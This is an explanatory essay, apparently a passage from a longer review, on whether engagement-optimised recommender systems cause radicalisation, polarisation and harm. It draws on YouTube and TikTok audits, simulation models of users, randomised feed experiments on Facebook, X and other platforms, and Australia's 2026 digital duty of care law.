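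The videos hardly became more extreme along the way. On a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right), the average for the very-right accounts went from 0.77 to 0.79, and the average for the very-left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79. But recommendations from channels on a list of 4,150 "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% of the total at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and then declined somewhat. About 36% of the accounts came across at least one. The accounts received about 90,000 such recommendations between them, so those that got any got about 2.5 on average. (The list is broad. It includes QAnon and white nationalist channels, but also socialists and religious conservatives.)

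*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", but the published version found no meaningful increase in extremity.

Haroon and colleagues argue that this method isolates the algorithm, because accounts with a viewing history get personalised recommendations, as real users do, and no human choices affect the results. But the accounts still select videos by a rule that the researchers set, which is to accept every recommendation. That rule does fit someone who leaves autoplay on and doesn't choose what plays next. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations. Iyer's *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes the researcher Manoel Ribeiro, who praised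 the audit's quality and scale but warned that it used neither real histories nor users with any agency.

The homepage results don't depend on this rule, because the researchers recorded each homepage before the account followed any recommendations. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. The researchers also trained just over thirty accounts on a mix of 40% very-left, 20% centrist and 40% very-right videos, and these accounts' homepages leaned heavily to the right. These findings describe what YouTube offers someone with a given history, so they would hold whatever that person chose to watch next.

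Researchers can give accounts a realistic history, as they did with the bots that replayed real people's viewing, but they still have to decide which recommendations each account follows. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, found at least 40 recommendations beside each video, which makes about 10 quadrillion possible paths of ten steps. They followed five: always the first recommendation, always the last, and three paths in between. Each path in effect assumes a different user, and an audit can test only a tiny fraction of them.

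Chandio and colleagues also varied the watch history and the starting video. Some accounts watched 32 fringe videos, on subjects such as the flat earth, and others watched 32 popular videos on the same subjects. Each then started from either a fringe or a popular video. The starting video affected the recommendations much more than the history did. An audit that starts from fringe videos may therefore find a "rabbit hole", while one that starts from popular videos finds that YouTube favours the mainstream. Chandio and colleagues also found that auditors can save effort by identifying an account by browser cookies instead of logging in, as Haroon and colleagues did, and that they needn't play every video to the end.

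Audits of TikTok have similar problems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits three years later. The work took about nine person-months, and the results had changed significantly. Small changes to the simulated user, such as slightly different interests or more frequent likes, could also alter the results. TikTok may also have ignored some of the accounts' actions, in which case its recommendations were not based on all the behaviour the researchers simulated.

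One response is to make audit accounts behave more like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates a user's attributes from their behaviour, so auditors can change one and hold the other constant. That would show whether a platform treats two kinds of people differently when they act alike, but not how either kind really acts. The earlier doubts about language models that simulate human users also apply.

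### Users whose tastes never change

Audits find that following recommendations leads to more extreme content, while browsing records suggest that recommendations aren't the main way people reach it. Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which both findings are true. (The first author is the Ribeiro who commented on the audit. He also led the study of YouTube commenters described earlier.)

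The simulation has 600 users, arranged in a line from left-wing to right-wing, and 600 items, of which 75 are far-left, 125 left, 200 centrist, 125 right and 75 far-right. A utility matrix, which stays the same throughout, gives the value $m_{ij}$ of each item *j* to each user *i*. Each topic is worth most to the users whose politics match it, and the far-left and far-right topics appeal to the narrowest groups. With the values that Ribeiro and colleagues chose, a user in the exact middle who picked freely from the catalogue would take a far-right item about once in 10,000 picks, while a user near the right-hand end would take one a little more than half the time.

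The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar users have consumed. It finds the ten users whose histories most resemble user *i*'s and gives item *j* the score

$$\hat{s}_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k \text{sim}(i,k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_k \text{sim}(i,k)}$$

where *k* runs over those ten users, $\text{sim}(i,k)$ measures how alike two histories are, and $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user *k* has consumed the item and 0 if not. With only three neighbours, whose similarities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an item that the first and last had consumed would score 0.7. The user sees 20 items they haven't yet consumed and picks one.

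To give the recommender some data, all the users first pick about 60 items each according to their tastes. Ribeiro and colleagues then choose a user at random, replace that user's history with a single item, and record what the user sees and picks next. They compare the picks with the topic's "relative utility",

$$r_{iq}=\frac{\sum_{j\in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in C} m_{ij}}$$

which is the share that topic *q* would have under the free-choice baseline described earlier, with *C* standing for the whole catalogue. A topic that the user picks less often than that is deamplified.

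In the first of two simulations, users pick at random from what they see, like an audit account that follows recommendations blindly. Wherever they start, they see more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who start with a far-right item, far-right recommendations rise from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. This rise is modest. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so their share of recommendations starts close to that level and ends about a third above it.

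In the second simulation, users start with an item from their favourite topic and pick according to their tastes. Those who start in the centre rarely see or pick anything from the extremes. Those who start on the far right don't see or pick substantially more far-right items than users who picked at random, and they never pick left-wing ones. No group picks extreme items more often than its relative utility for them would predict, and on average the recommender deamplifies them.

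The recommender works the same way in both simulations, so the difference comes from the users. When users can choose, most pass over items that appeal to only a few people. Even fans of these items get fewer of them than they would pick for themselves, which would explain why they subscribe to channels or follow links from other sites.

The simulation can't show whether YouTube changes people's politics, because its utility matrix is fixed and nobody in it could become more extreme, whatever they watched. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried only one set of parameters. They compare their work to an "existence proof", meaning it shows that a simple model can account for both findings, not that YouTube works like the model.

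They also point out that the result depends on how niche a topic is, not how extreme it is, so it might apply to videos about Japanese carpentry as well as far-right ones. The result therefore gives little reassurance about harmful material with wide appeal. A white nationalist lecture bores or repels most people, but many of them will stop to read an angry post about the other party.

### Users whose tastes move

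Fixed tastes can make engagement ranking look better still. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that under certain conditions the ranking that gets the most clicks also does the least harm. (Three of the six authors worked at Meta.)

In their model the platform never recommends anything harmful, but harmful items exist elsewhere on the internet. At each step, the user either clicks on a recommendation or rejects them all and picks something from the whole internet. If *h* is the chance that such a free pick is harmful, the overall chance of harm is

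$$p_{\text{harm}}=(1-p_{\text{click}})\,h$$

The platform tries to get clicks while avoiding harm, which it penalises by a factor $\lambda$. Its objective is therefore

$$p_{\text{click}}-\lambda\, p_{\text{harm}}=(1+\lambda h)\,p_{\text{click}}-\lambda h$$

If tastes are fixed, *h* is a constant and the platform can change only the chance of a click. The best policy is then to show whatever gets the most clicks, however large the penalty for harm. For example, if *h* is 20%, a feed that users click on 80% of the time leads to harm in 4% of steps, while one they click on half the time leads to harm in 10%.

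The proof is sound, but it assumes that the platform has removed every harmful item, which no large platform has managed. If some remain, the feed with the most clicks may also show the most harmful items. The model also leaves out hours that users later regret.

Chee and colleagues then let tastes move towards whatever the user consumes. If $u_t$ represents the user's tastes at step *t*, $u_0$ the tastes they are naturally inclined to, and *v* the item they have just consumed, then on average

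$$u_{t+1}=\beta u_0+\alpha v+(1-\alpha-\beta)u_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pull of the item and $\beta$ is the pull of the user's natural inclinations. Now *h* depends on the recommendations, because a harmless item can give people a taste for similar, harmful ones.

Suppose a platform can recommend either day-trading tips or a budgeting course, and the harmful items are fraudulent investment sites. The figures are invented, but the example works the same way as one in Chee and colleagues' proofs.

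| | Day trading | Budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 80% | 79% |
| Chance that a free pick is harmful, with fixed tastes | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of harm, with fixed tastes | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Chance that a free pick is harmful, once tastes have moved | 50% | 2% |
| Overall chance of harm, once tastes have moved | 10% | 0.4% |

A platform that assumes users' tastes are fixed recommends day trading over the budgeting course and expects slightly less harm as a result. If tastes change, recommending day trading causes over twenty times as much harm as recommending the course would, and gains only one extra click in a hundred.

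If a platform treats the user's tastes as fixed each time it chooses what to recommend, it keeps choosing the item with the most clicks, even if it regularly updates its estimate of those tastes. The earlier theorem applies at every update, so the penalty for harm has no effect. Chee and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be worse than the best one by any amount. Their method calculates how each change in the recommendations would eventually change the user and takes that into account when choosing.

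The test used simulated users whose initial tastes came from real film ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's guide for parents rated it "Severe" for violence, sex, drugs or similar content. The table shows the results for action films after the users' tastes had settled.

| How the recommender chooses | Clicks | Harmful picks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 16.2% |
| Most clicks, assuming fixed tastes | 78% | 7.1% |
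| Allowing for changing tastes | 81% | 5.5% |

Engagement ranking causes less than half the harm of a random feed, because users reject most of the random suggestions and look elsewhere. But it causes about 29% more harm than the recommender that allows for changing tastes. That recommender also gets slightly more clicks, so in this simulation a platform could reduce harm without losing engagement.

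Watching a violent film does most adults little harm, and Chee and colleagues chose how strongly films would affect the users in their model. When they made these users hold more firmly to their natural inclinations, the method's advantage shrank.

The direction tastes move in matters as well as the speed. In this model, a left-wing reader who reads right-wing articles moves to the right. In the user-tampering simulation described earlier, right-wing articles pushed left-wing readers further left. Adding articles from the other side to everyone's feed would therefore moderate people in the first model and polarise them in the second.

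### Reasoners and creatures of habit

A feed can affect users who are neither impulsive nor gullible. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, Belkin and Madsen (2025) simulated users as rational Bayesians, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability when they see new evidence. Personalised recommendations still increased polarisation by a small but statistically significant amount. Giving users a taste for novelty didn't significantly reduce it.

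Rational people can polarise when their feeds show them different posts. Suppose two people each think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each post for or against it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. One sees seven posts for the claim and three against. The four extra posts in favour raise the odds to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so that person becomes 84% sure that the claim is true. The other sees the reverse and becomes 84% sure that it is false. Both have reasoned correctly from the posts, except that neither has allowed for how the feed selected them. Somebody who knew about the selection would give the posts less weight, so modelling a user as "rational" also involves an assumption about how much people know about their feeds.

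Habit is another possibility. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who learn in two ways at once. One part of the user learns by habit which actions have paid off, and the other plans ahead. The value of an action is a mixture of the two,

$$Q=w\,Q_{\text{plan}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

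where *w* is the influence of planning. Suppose that habit values another hour of scrolling at 10 and going out at 4, while planning values them at 2 and 6. Someone who takes the action with the higher value will go out if *w* is above 0.6 and keep scrolling if it is below. Like the two-selves model described earlier, this allows people to do what they would advise themselves against. The difference is that the habit comes from learning, so a recommender can strengthen it.

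Livella and colleagues placed these users in a small artificial world where short sessions on social media can turn into long ones, which have unpleasant after-effects. They ran the same engagement-maximising recommender on different populations. Users who found most of the content addictive mostly ended up addicted, meaning they kept choosing short-term rewards over what was best for them in the long run, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform and did healthier things. Testing the recommender on only one population would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

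Livella and colleagues then paired the recommender with a second one that gains reward when users stay away and loses it when sessions run long. In an early version, many users eventually left altogether. When both recommenders learned from every interaction, moderate use became more stable and addiction fell substantially across the populations. The users were simulated, though, and the researchers chose how addictive the content would be for each group.

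### Finding out which user is realistic

Researchers can check a conclusion by testing the same recommender with a different user model. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the user model and is only as good as the evidence for that model. Some user models allow only one result, so that result isn't really a finding. For example, an audit account that accepts every recommendation can't show that people avoid extreme videos, and a simulation can't show that a feed radicalises anyone if it keeps users' tastes fixed.

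Livella and colleagues' remedy passes a limited version of this check, since it reduced addiction in more than one population. Haroon and colleagues' finding of right-leaning homepages would also pass, since it doesn't depend on how users choose. The conclusion that YouTube's audits and browsing records can both be right would pass too, because one consistent example is enough to show it. The claim that engagement ranking minimises harm fails if users' tastes can change.

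Better data could also show which user model is closest to real people. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* notes that viewing histories alone can't separate user demand from the effect of recommendations, so researchers also need to know what was on the screen when people chose. In the invented feed, anyone who could see the 20 items as well as the picks would soon tell the random user, who picks extreme items 15% of the time, from the steady user, who picks them 1.7% of the time.

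The other two users are harder to tell apart. The changing user's extreme picks rise from 1.7% to 3.4%, 6.6%, 12%, 22% and 36% as the weight doubles five times. Between the third and fourth doublings they pass through 18%, which is the impulsive user's constant rate. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two users from a single measurement at that point, but could by following them for several months.

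Even a long record of clicks might not distinguish the impulsive user from one with a constant, slight liking for extreme items (a weight of about 1.26), since both pick them 18% of the time. Researchers could ask people the next morning what they had wanted to see, or have them choose tomorrow's videos today, with nothing on the screen to tempt them. When choosing in advance, the impulsive user would pick far fewer extreme videos than usual, and the other user would pick about the same number.

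In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) combined 22.9 million film ratings with viewers' content warnings for things such as gore or a parent's death. They also combined 45.9 million "kudos", or likes, on fan fiction with content warnings. They then trained standard personalised recommenders on the two collections and examined the top 100 suggestions for each of 1,000 users. On average, warnings were rarer among these suggestions than among the works those users had liked, random suggestions or the most popular works.

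This is some evidence that personalisation doesn't favour upsetting material by itself, at least for films and fan fiction. But Kovacs and colleagues' recommenders made one set of suggestions each, and nobody reacted to them, so the test couldn't detect a feedback loop. The data also record only what people rated or liked, not what they saw and passed over. They could help researchers estimate the tastes of users whose tastes are stable, but not find out whether a feed changes people's tastes. To find that out, researchers would have to change the feed and follow the same people over time.

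## Experiments that change the ranking and keep the users

Randomly assigning people to different feeds and tracking them over time is also the most direct test of the objective explanation. Suppose a platform gives a new ranking to a randomly chosen half of 5,000 users. The two halves will have much the same tastes, friends and temperaments, including traits that nobody thought to measure. They also draw on nearly the same posts, since 2,500 people are too few to change what millions of others write. If the halves later differ by more than chance would explain, the new ranking caused the difference. Researchers also don't need to assume a model of user behaviour, because real people make the choices.

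Most of these experiments change more than the objective. A chronological feed usually leaves out strangers' posts, so the pool of posts changes along with the ranking. Some participants also switch back to their old feed. Researchers usually handle this by comparing people by the feed they were randomly assigned, whether or not they kept using it. This keeps the comparison fair but tends to understate the feed's effect on those who use it.

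### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments, which the researchers ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the United States took part for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Some kept the usual ranked feed, and the others got a chronological one.

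People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. So Facebook's ranking seemed to increase one harm, hostility, and reduce another, false content.

None of this measurably changed people's opinions on political issues, their feelings about the two parties or their political knowledge. This is good evidence that taking established users off the ranked feed for three months has little effect on their politics.

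Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking during the study, after the election, to limit false claims about voter fraud. They showed that these changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw. The experiment therefore partly compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, and readers who concluded that the normal ranking protects people from misinformation may have been wrong.

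The objection matters most for the finding on untrustworthy sources and less for the drop in time spent, which we'd expect from a duller feed. It also makes the finding on attitudes less general than it seemed, because the usual ranking might have had effects that the cautious one did not.

The emergency changes suggest that a company can quickly cut misinformation by changing how it ranks posts, without waiting for users' preferences to change. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison, because the news also changed in the weeks after the election.

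### Switching the ranking on and off on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that moved people both onto and off a ranked feed, whereas the Meta experiment only took them off. The researchers ran their experiment without X's help in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The survey company YouGov recruited American users who were active at least several times a month, and 4,965 completed the study.

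Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let them measure separately the effects of switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one and of switching back the other way.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed.

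| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed was slightly more conservative, but the largest political change was that it showed fewer posts from journalists and more from activists. The next table shows people's answers to the survey at the end of the experiment.

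| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
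| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching to the ranked feed moved people towards conservative positions on all three political questions. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Leaving the ranked feed did not reverse this shift, as the index moved by 0.02 in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

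On the political questions, the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout differ from the other three groups, which resemble each other. We would expect this if any period on the ranked feed had a lasting effect. But people were randomly assigned only within each pair of columns, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar characteristics don't explain the pattern, but they can't rule out personality differences that the survey didn't cover, such as how much control people like to have.

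They do have evidence for another explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. If this explanation is right, real chronological feeds have the problem that Lum and Lazovich simulated and are a poor baseline for anyone who has used a ranked feed for years.

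Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so this evidence is more limited than the evidence on attitudes. The attitude shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The experiment shows that ranking can change political opinions, but not that the engagement objective was responsible. The ranked feed may have been more conservative because conservative posts got more reactions, or because the company wanted it that way. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. People on both sides of politics would also recognise hatred of opponents as a harm, but they wouldn't agree that a shift to the right is one.

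### Moving only the hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed much less of the feed. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their ranked feed for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic measures. The extension moved these posts down for some participants, moved them up for others, and kept X's order for a control group.

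People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more of them felt colder by about the same amount. The effect didn't detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

This experiment is close to the baseline in which the same pool of posts is ranked for a different objective. The participants and posts stayed the same, and the extension in effect added a weight on hostility to X's scoring formula, which the researchers could make positive or negative. Unlike the experiment that hid toxic posts, this one didn't leave people with less to read, so it is some of the clearest evidence that the order of posts affects hostility between groups.

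Two points is a small change, and ten days is too short to tell whether it would grow, level off or fade as people got used to the new feed. The result need not conflict with the experiments by Guess and Gauthier, in which the choice of feed had no effect on feelings about the other party. A chronological feed also contains hostile posts, and switching feeds changes many things at once, some of whose effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only exposure to hostile posts, the factor most likely to matter.

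### Random content on an Indian platform

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Aarushi Kalra (2025) replaced ranking with random content in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Users who got random content saw 27% fewer toxic posts than those who kept the normal ranking.

According to Kalra, the 27% fall in exposure to toxic posts happened mainly because users with a greater interest in toxic content spent less time on the platform. The result is therefore not a clear success for the objective explanation. The number of toxic posts someone sees is the number of posts they see multiplied by the proportion that are toxic. For example, a hypothetical user who sees 1,000 posts a month, 5% of them toxic, sees 50 toxic posts. If he gets bored and sees only 760 posts, 4.8% of them toxic, he sees about 36 toxic posts, which is 27% fewer even though the mix has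 barely changed.

These users also became more likely to engage with the toxic posts they still saw, as if they had a taste for this material and were compensating for seeing less of it. Kalra's survey evidence suggests that people also moved to other platforms. If the man in the example spends his free hour on another app where 5% of posts are toxic, he may see as many toxic posts as before, even though the first platform's statistics have improved.

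This is the strongest experimental evidence here that the harms come from content volume and user choice. The users who most wanted toxic content didn't lose interest when the ranking stopped supplying it. But their interest may itself have come from months of ranked feeds, and switching to a random feed is a drastic change that makes every kind of content worse. People might have stayed if the platform had stopped recommending abuse but kept matching them with cricket and film songs.

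### Rewarding likes and sorting people by politics

These experiments changed each person's feed but left the rest of the platform unchanged. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built small news rankings in which each participant's clicks affected what later participants saw (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*).

Each ranking contained ten articles about one event, two from each of five political leanings. A participant clicked on one article, read it, and said whether they would like or share it. The researchers first showed 432 Americans the articles in random order and used their choices to fit a model, in which the probability that user *u* clicks on article *n* is

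$$P(n\mid u)=\frac{\beta^{\,10-r_n}\,C_{n,u}}{\sum_k \beta^{\,10-r_k}\,C_{k,u}}$$

where $r_n$ is the article's position in the list, $C_{n,u}$ is the appeal that its leaning has for someone with that user's politics, and $\beta$ is the advantage of being one place higher. They estimated $\beta$ at 1.09, so the top article gets about 2.2 times as many clicks as the tenth if both are equally appealing. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with extreme views said they would like or share what they read 47–50% of the time, compared with 30–40% for everybody else.

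In the main experiment, 1,534 participants each took part in a session of up to 40 minutes. It compared two ways of ordering the articles. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list, and each click added one point to an article's popularity. In the other version, a like or share added another 100 points, and people on the left, in the centre and on the right each had a separate list that counted only their own group's behaviour.

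The large reward gives extra influence to the users who react most. If extreme users like or share 48% of the articles they click on and other users 35%, an extreme user's click is worth 49 points on average, compared with 36 for anyone else's. An extreme user therefore has about a third more influence over what the next person sees.

The table shows where articles of each leaning ended up on average, with 1 being the top of the list.

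| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, seen by everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Engagement and separate lists: left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Engagement and separate lists: centre | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Engagement and separate lists: right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

People on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than under the neutral ranking, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Clicking by people in the centre didn't change significantly. The researchers measured only clicks, so we don't know whether anyone's opinions changed.

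Content volume can't explain this result, because both versions had the same ten articles. People's preferences do matter, since the ranking had nothing to amplify until extreme users reacted more. But the same kinds of people made more moderate choices when likes carried no extra weight and everyone shared one list.

Participants got both changes or neither, so we can't tell from the experiment which one produced the results. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulations, where both raised extremism and polarisation, but separate lists had the stronger effect. This is a problem for a simple version of the objective explanation. In the scoring formula at the start, the reward for likes is part of the weights *w*, while personalisation comes in through the predictions *p* for each user. If the simulations are right, a company that corrected its weights but kept sorting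 people by politics would leave much of the polarisation in place.

Each combination of topic and version also had only three lists. People who used the same list influenced each other, so 250 clicks on one list are less informative than 250 independent clicks. The pattern held when the researchers grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but they had too few lists to test significance by comparing whole lists. However, the simulations predicted the choices in the main experiment well.

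### A bedtime campaign that retrained the recommender

An experiment can also change the recommender unintentionally. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to encourage users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and left the other users' rankings unchanged.

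During the campaign week, the users who got the boost increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. They kept using the platform more for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's inaccurate estimates of what users like. Suppose it wrongly estimates that a woman dislikes celebrity videos. It rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate, and one video watched to the end isn't enough to change the estimate. When the campaign puts ten of them in her feed, she watches most of them, and the recommender starts showing her other videos about celebrities. It keeps the updated estimate after the boost ends.

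This account fits the persistence of the effect better than the idea that people just enjoyed the novelty of being reprimanded by a film star. Like the man who discovered a gardening channel, users may have had the taste all along. The researchers present the outcome as a better match between people and videos, but it is doubtful that people were better off, since some of the extra viewing took place in the early hours of the morning.

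The campaign tried to change users' behaviour but left the objective unchanged. Because the recommender still learned from engagement, it learned from the reminders what else would keep people watching. Other remedies aimed at users, such as warnings, media literacy videos and prompts to take a break, could go wrong in the same way. A company that checked only whether people had seen the reminders would have considered the campaign a success.

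### Why the results differ

The results from Meta's platforms and X conflict less than they seem to, because taking people off a ranked feed didn't change their political attitudes in either experiment. Attitudes changed only when Gauthier and colleagues put people on a ranked feed on X, and nobody has tested that on Facebook. The 2020 experiment therefore doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm has no political effect or that X is more persuasive than Facebook.

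The studies also measured different outcomes. Most people have settled feelings about the two parties, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, but may have no firm view of a new criminal investigation or a foreign president. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on these less settled opinions. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but they chose the posts most likely to affect those feelings.

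Platform and date matter because the recommenders were different. Facebook's was under emergency rules for part of the study. X's was under a new owner, and the company has since replaced it. A ranking that pushes nearly everyone in the same direction, as X's apparently did, will show up in average opinions, while one that makes the left more left-wing and the right more right-wing may not. (It should show up in measures of polarisation, which Guess and colleagues did include.)

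Longer experiments didn't find larger effects. A three-month experiment on Facebook didn't change political attitudes, a ten-day experiment on X shifted feelings by 2 points, and a single-session experiment changed which articles people clicked on. The shorter experiments made more targeted changes and measured outcomes that respond faster. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show the effects of using a different feed for years.

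The most important limitation is that nearly all these experiments changed the feeds of individual users. If one woman gets a chronological feed, her friends still have ranked ones and still write and share the posts that do well there. Suppose, with invented figures, that she sees 6 hostile posts a day under engagement ranking and 4 with a chronological feed. If everyone switched and people then stopped writing hostile posts to get attention, she might see only 2. The experiment would measure a drop of 2, but the full effect would be a drop of 4. The experiment could also overstate the benefit, if prolific and angry people found that posting forty times a day got them to the top of everyone's chronological feed.

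D'Ignazi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting a whole audience shape each ranking, but nobody could write new articles. A real platform could randomise whole cities or language communities instead of individuals. That would reduce statistical power, because the effective sample size for 20 cities would be closer to 20 than to 20 million.

Studies in which people leave a platform altogether give a rough idea of what feed experiments can miss. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. During the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, although that result didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Leaving removes the ranking, the followed accounts and everything people post, so these studies can't show which of them was responsible. But they suggest that a null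 result from changing the feed doesn't mean the platform has no effect.

### Letting Australians opt out

Australia will soon try a version of the chronological feed nationwide. The government published draft legislation for a "digital duty of care" in September 2026, and parliament passed the bill on 25 November. The Senate voted 36 to 23 in favour, with the opposition against, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The law takes effect in 12 months, according to The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*, so there is no evidence yet on how it works. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater.

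Under the draft rules on feeds, called "My Feed, My Way", platforms must ask new and existing users over 16 whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). Those who decline will see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out* reported that the government called this neither an opt-in nor an opt-out, because a pop-up would offer both. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reported that most experts would have preferred a default without algorithmic content.

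The experiments suggest that the choice of whether to use a ranked feed will matter more for new users than for long-standing ones. Someone who declines a ranked feed after using it for ten years will still follow the accounts it led them to, and on X that was enough to keep political opinions unchanged. A new user who declines it could avoid being led to those accounts. This is an inference, since the chronological users in Gauthier and colleagues' study weren't new to X, but it is a reason to carefully design the question that new users see.

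Existing users who opt out will probably spend less time on the platforms, as those in the 2020 experiment did, and people who regret their scrolling may be glad of that. They may also see more political posts and more posts from unreliable sources. The people who most enjoy toxic content are presumably the least likely to opt out of a feed that supplies it. Kalra's users had no choice about losing their ranking, and many seem to have gone elsewhere, but Australians who like their recommendations can keep them.

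An opt-out also does little for third parties, such as the man whose address is circulating in his town, because the people who might attack him can keep their ranked feeds.

The law rests only partly on the explanation that the optimisation objective causes harm. It also requires platforms to protect under-18s from several kinds of content, including pornography, bullying and material that encourages eating disorders. None of these experiments tests that remedy, because they all left the available content largely unchanged. Stricter moderation may also lead platforms to delete more posts that are acceptable. Some industry groups had warned that platforms would do this to avoid fines, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The regulator will be able to investigate with fake accounts, which have the same limits as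 researchers' audit accounts.

There is a good case for changing the objective instead of removing the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostility a little while keeping a ranked feed, and ranking by stated preferences made Twitter users happier than Twitter's own ranking did. Neither approach lets the most frequent posters dominate the feed. A platform could keep recommending the bicycle repairs and comedians people like, while lowering the posts that they or their opponents would be better off without.

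But someone has to decide what counts as hostility, and a government or company with that power could use it to bury criticism. A chronological feed is crude, but anyone can check whether a platform is providing one.

The Australian law may allow an option between full recommendations and none. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) criticised the all-or-nothing choice because some people want a limited number of recommendations alongside the accounts they follow, but added that the draft could require the tools to allow this. Under the draft, platforms would have to build the tools as the minister directs, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). If the final law keeps that provision, a minister could direct platforms to offer a third option, a feed ranked by what users say they want.

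A minister could also ask platforms to introduce the pop-up in different regions at randomly chosen times. Millions of people would face the same choice a few months apart, so researchers could compare whole communities instead of scattered individuals. They could measure how many people opt out, whether those people keep to their choice, and whether local politicians and creators post differently once part of their audience has stopped using a ranked feed.
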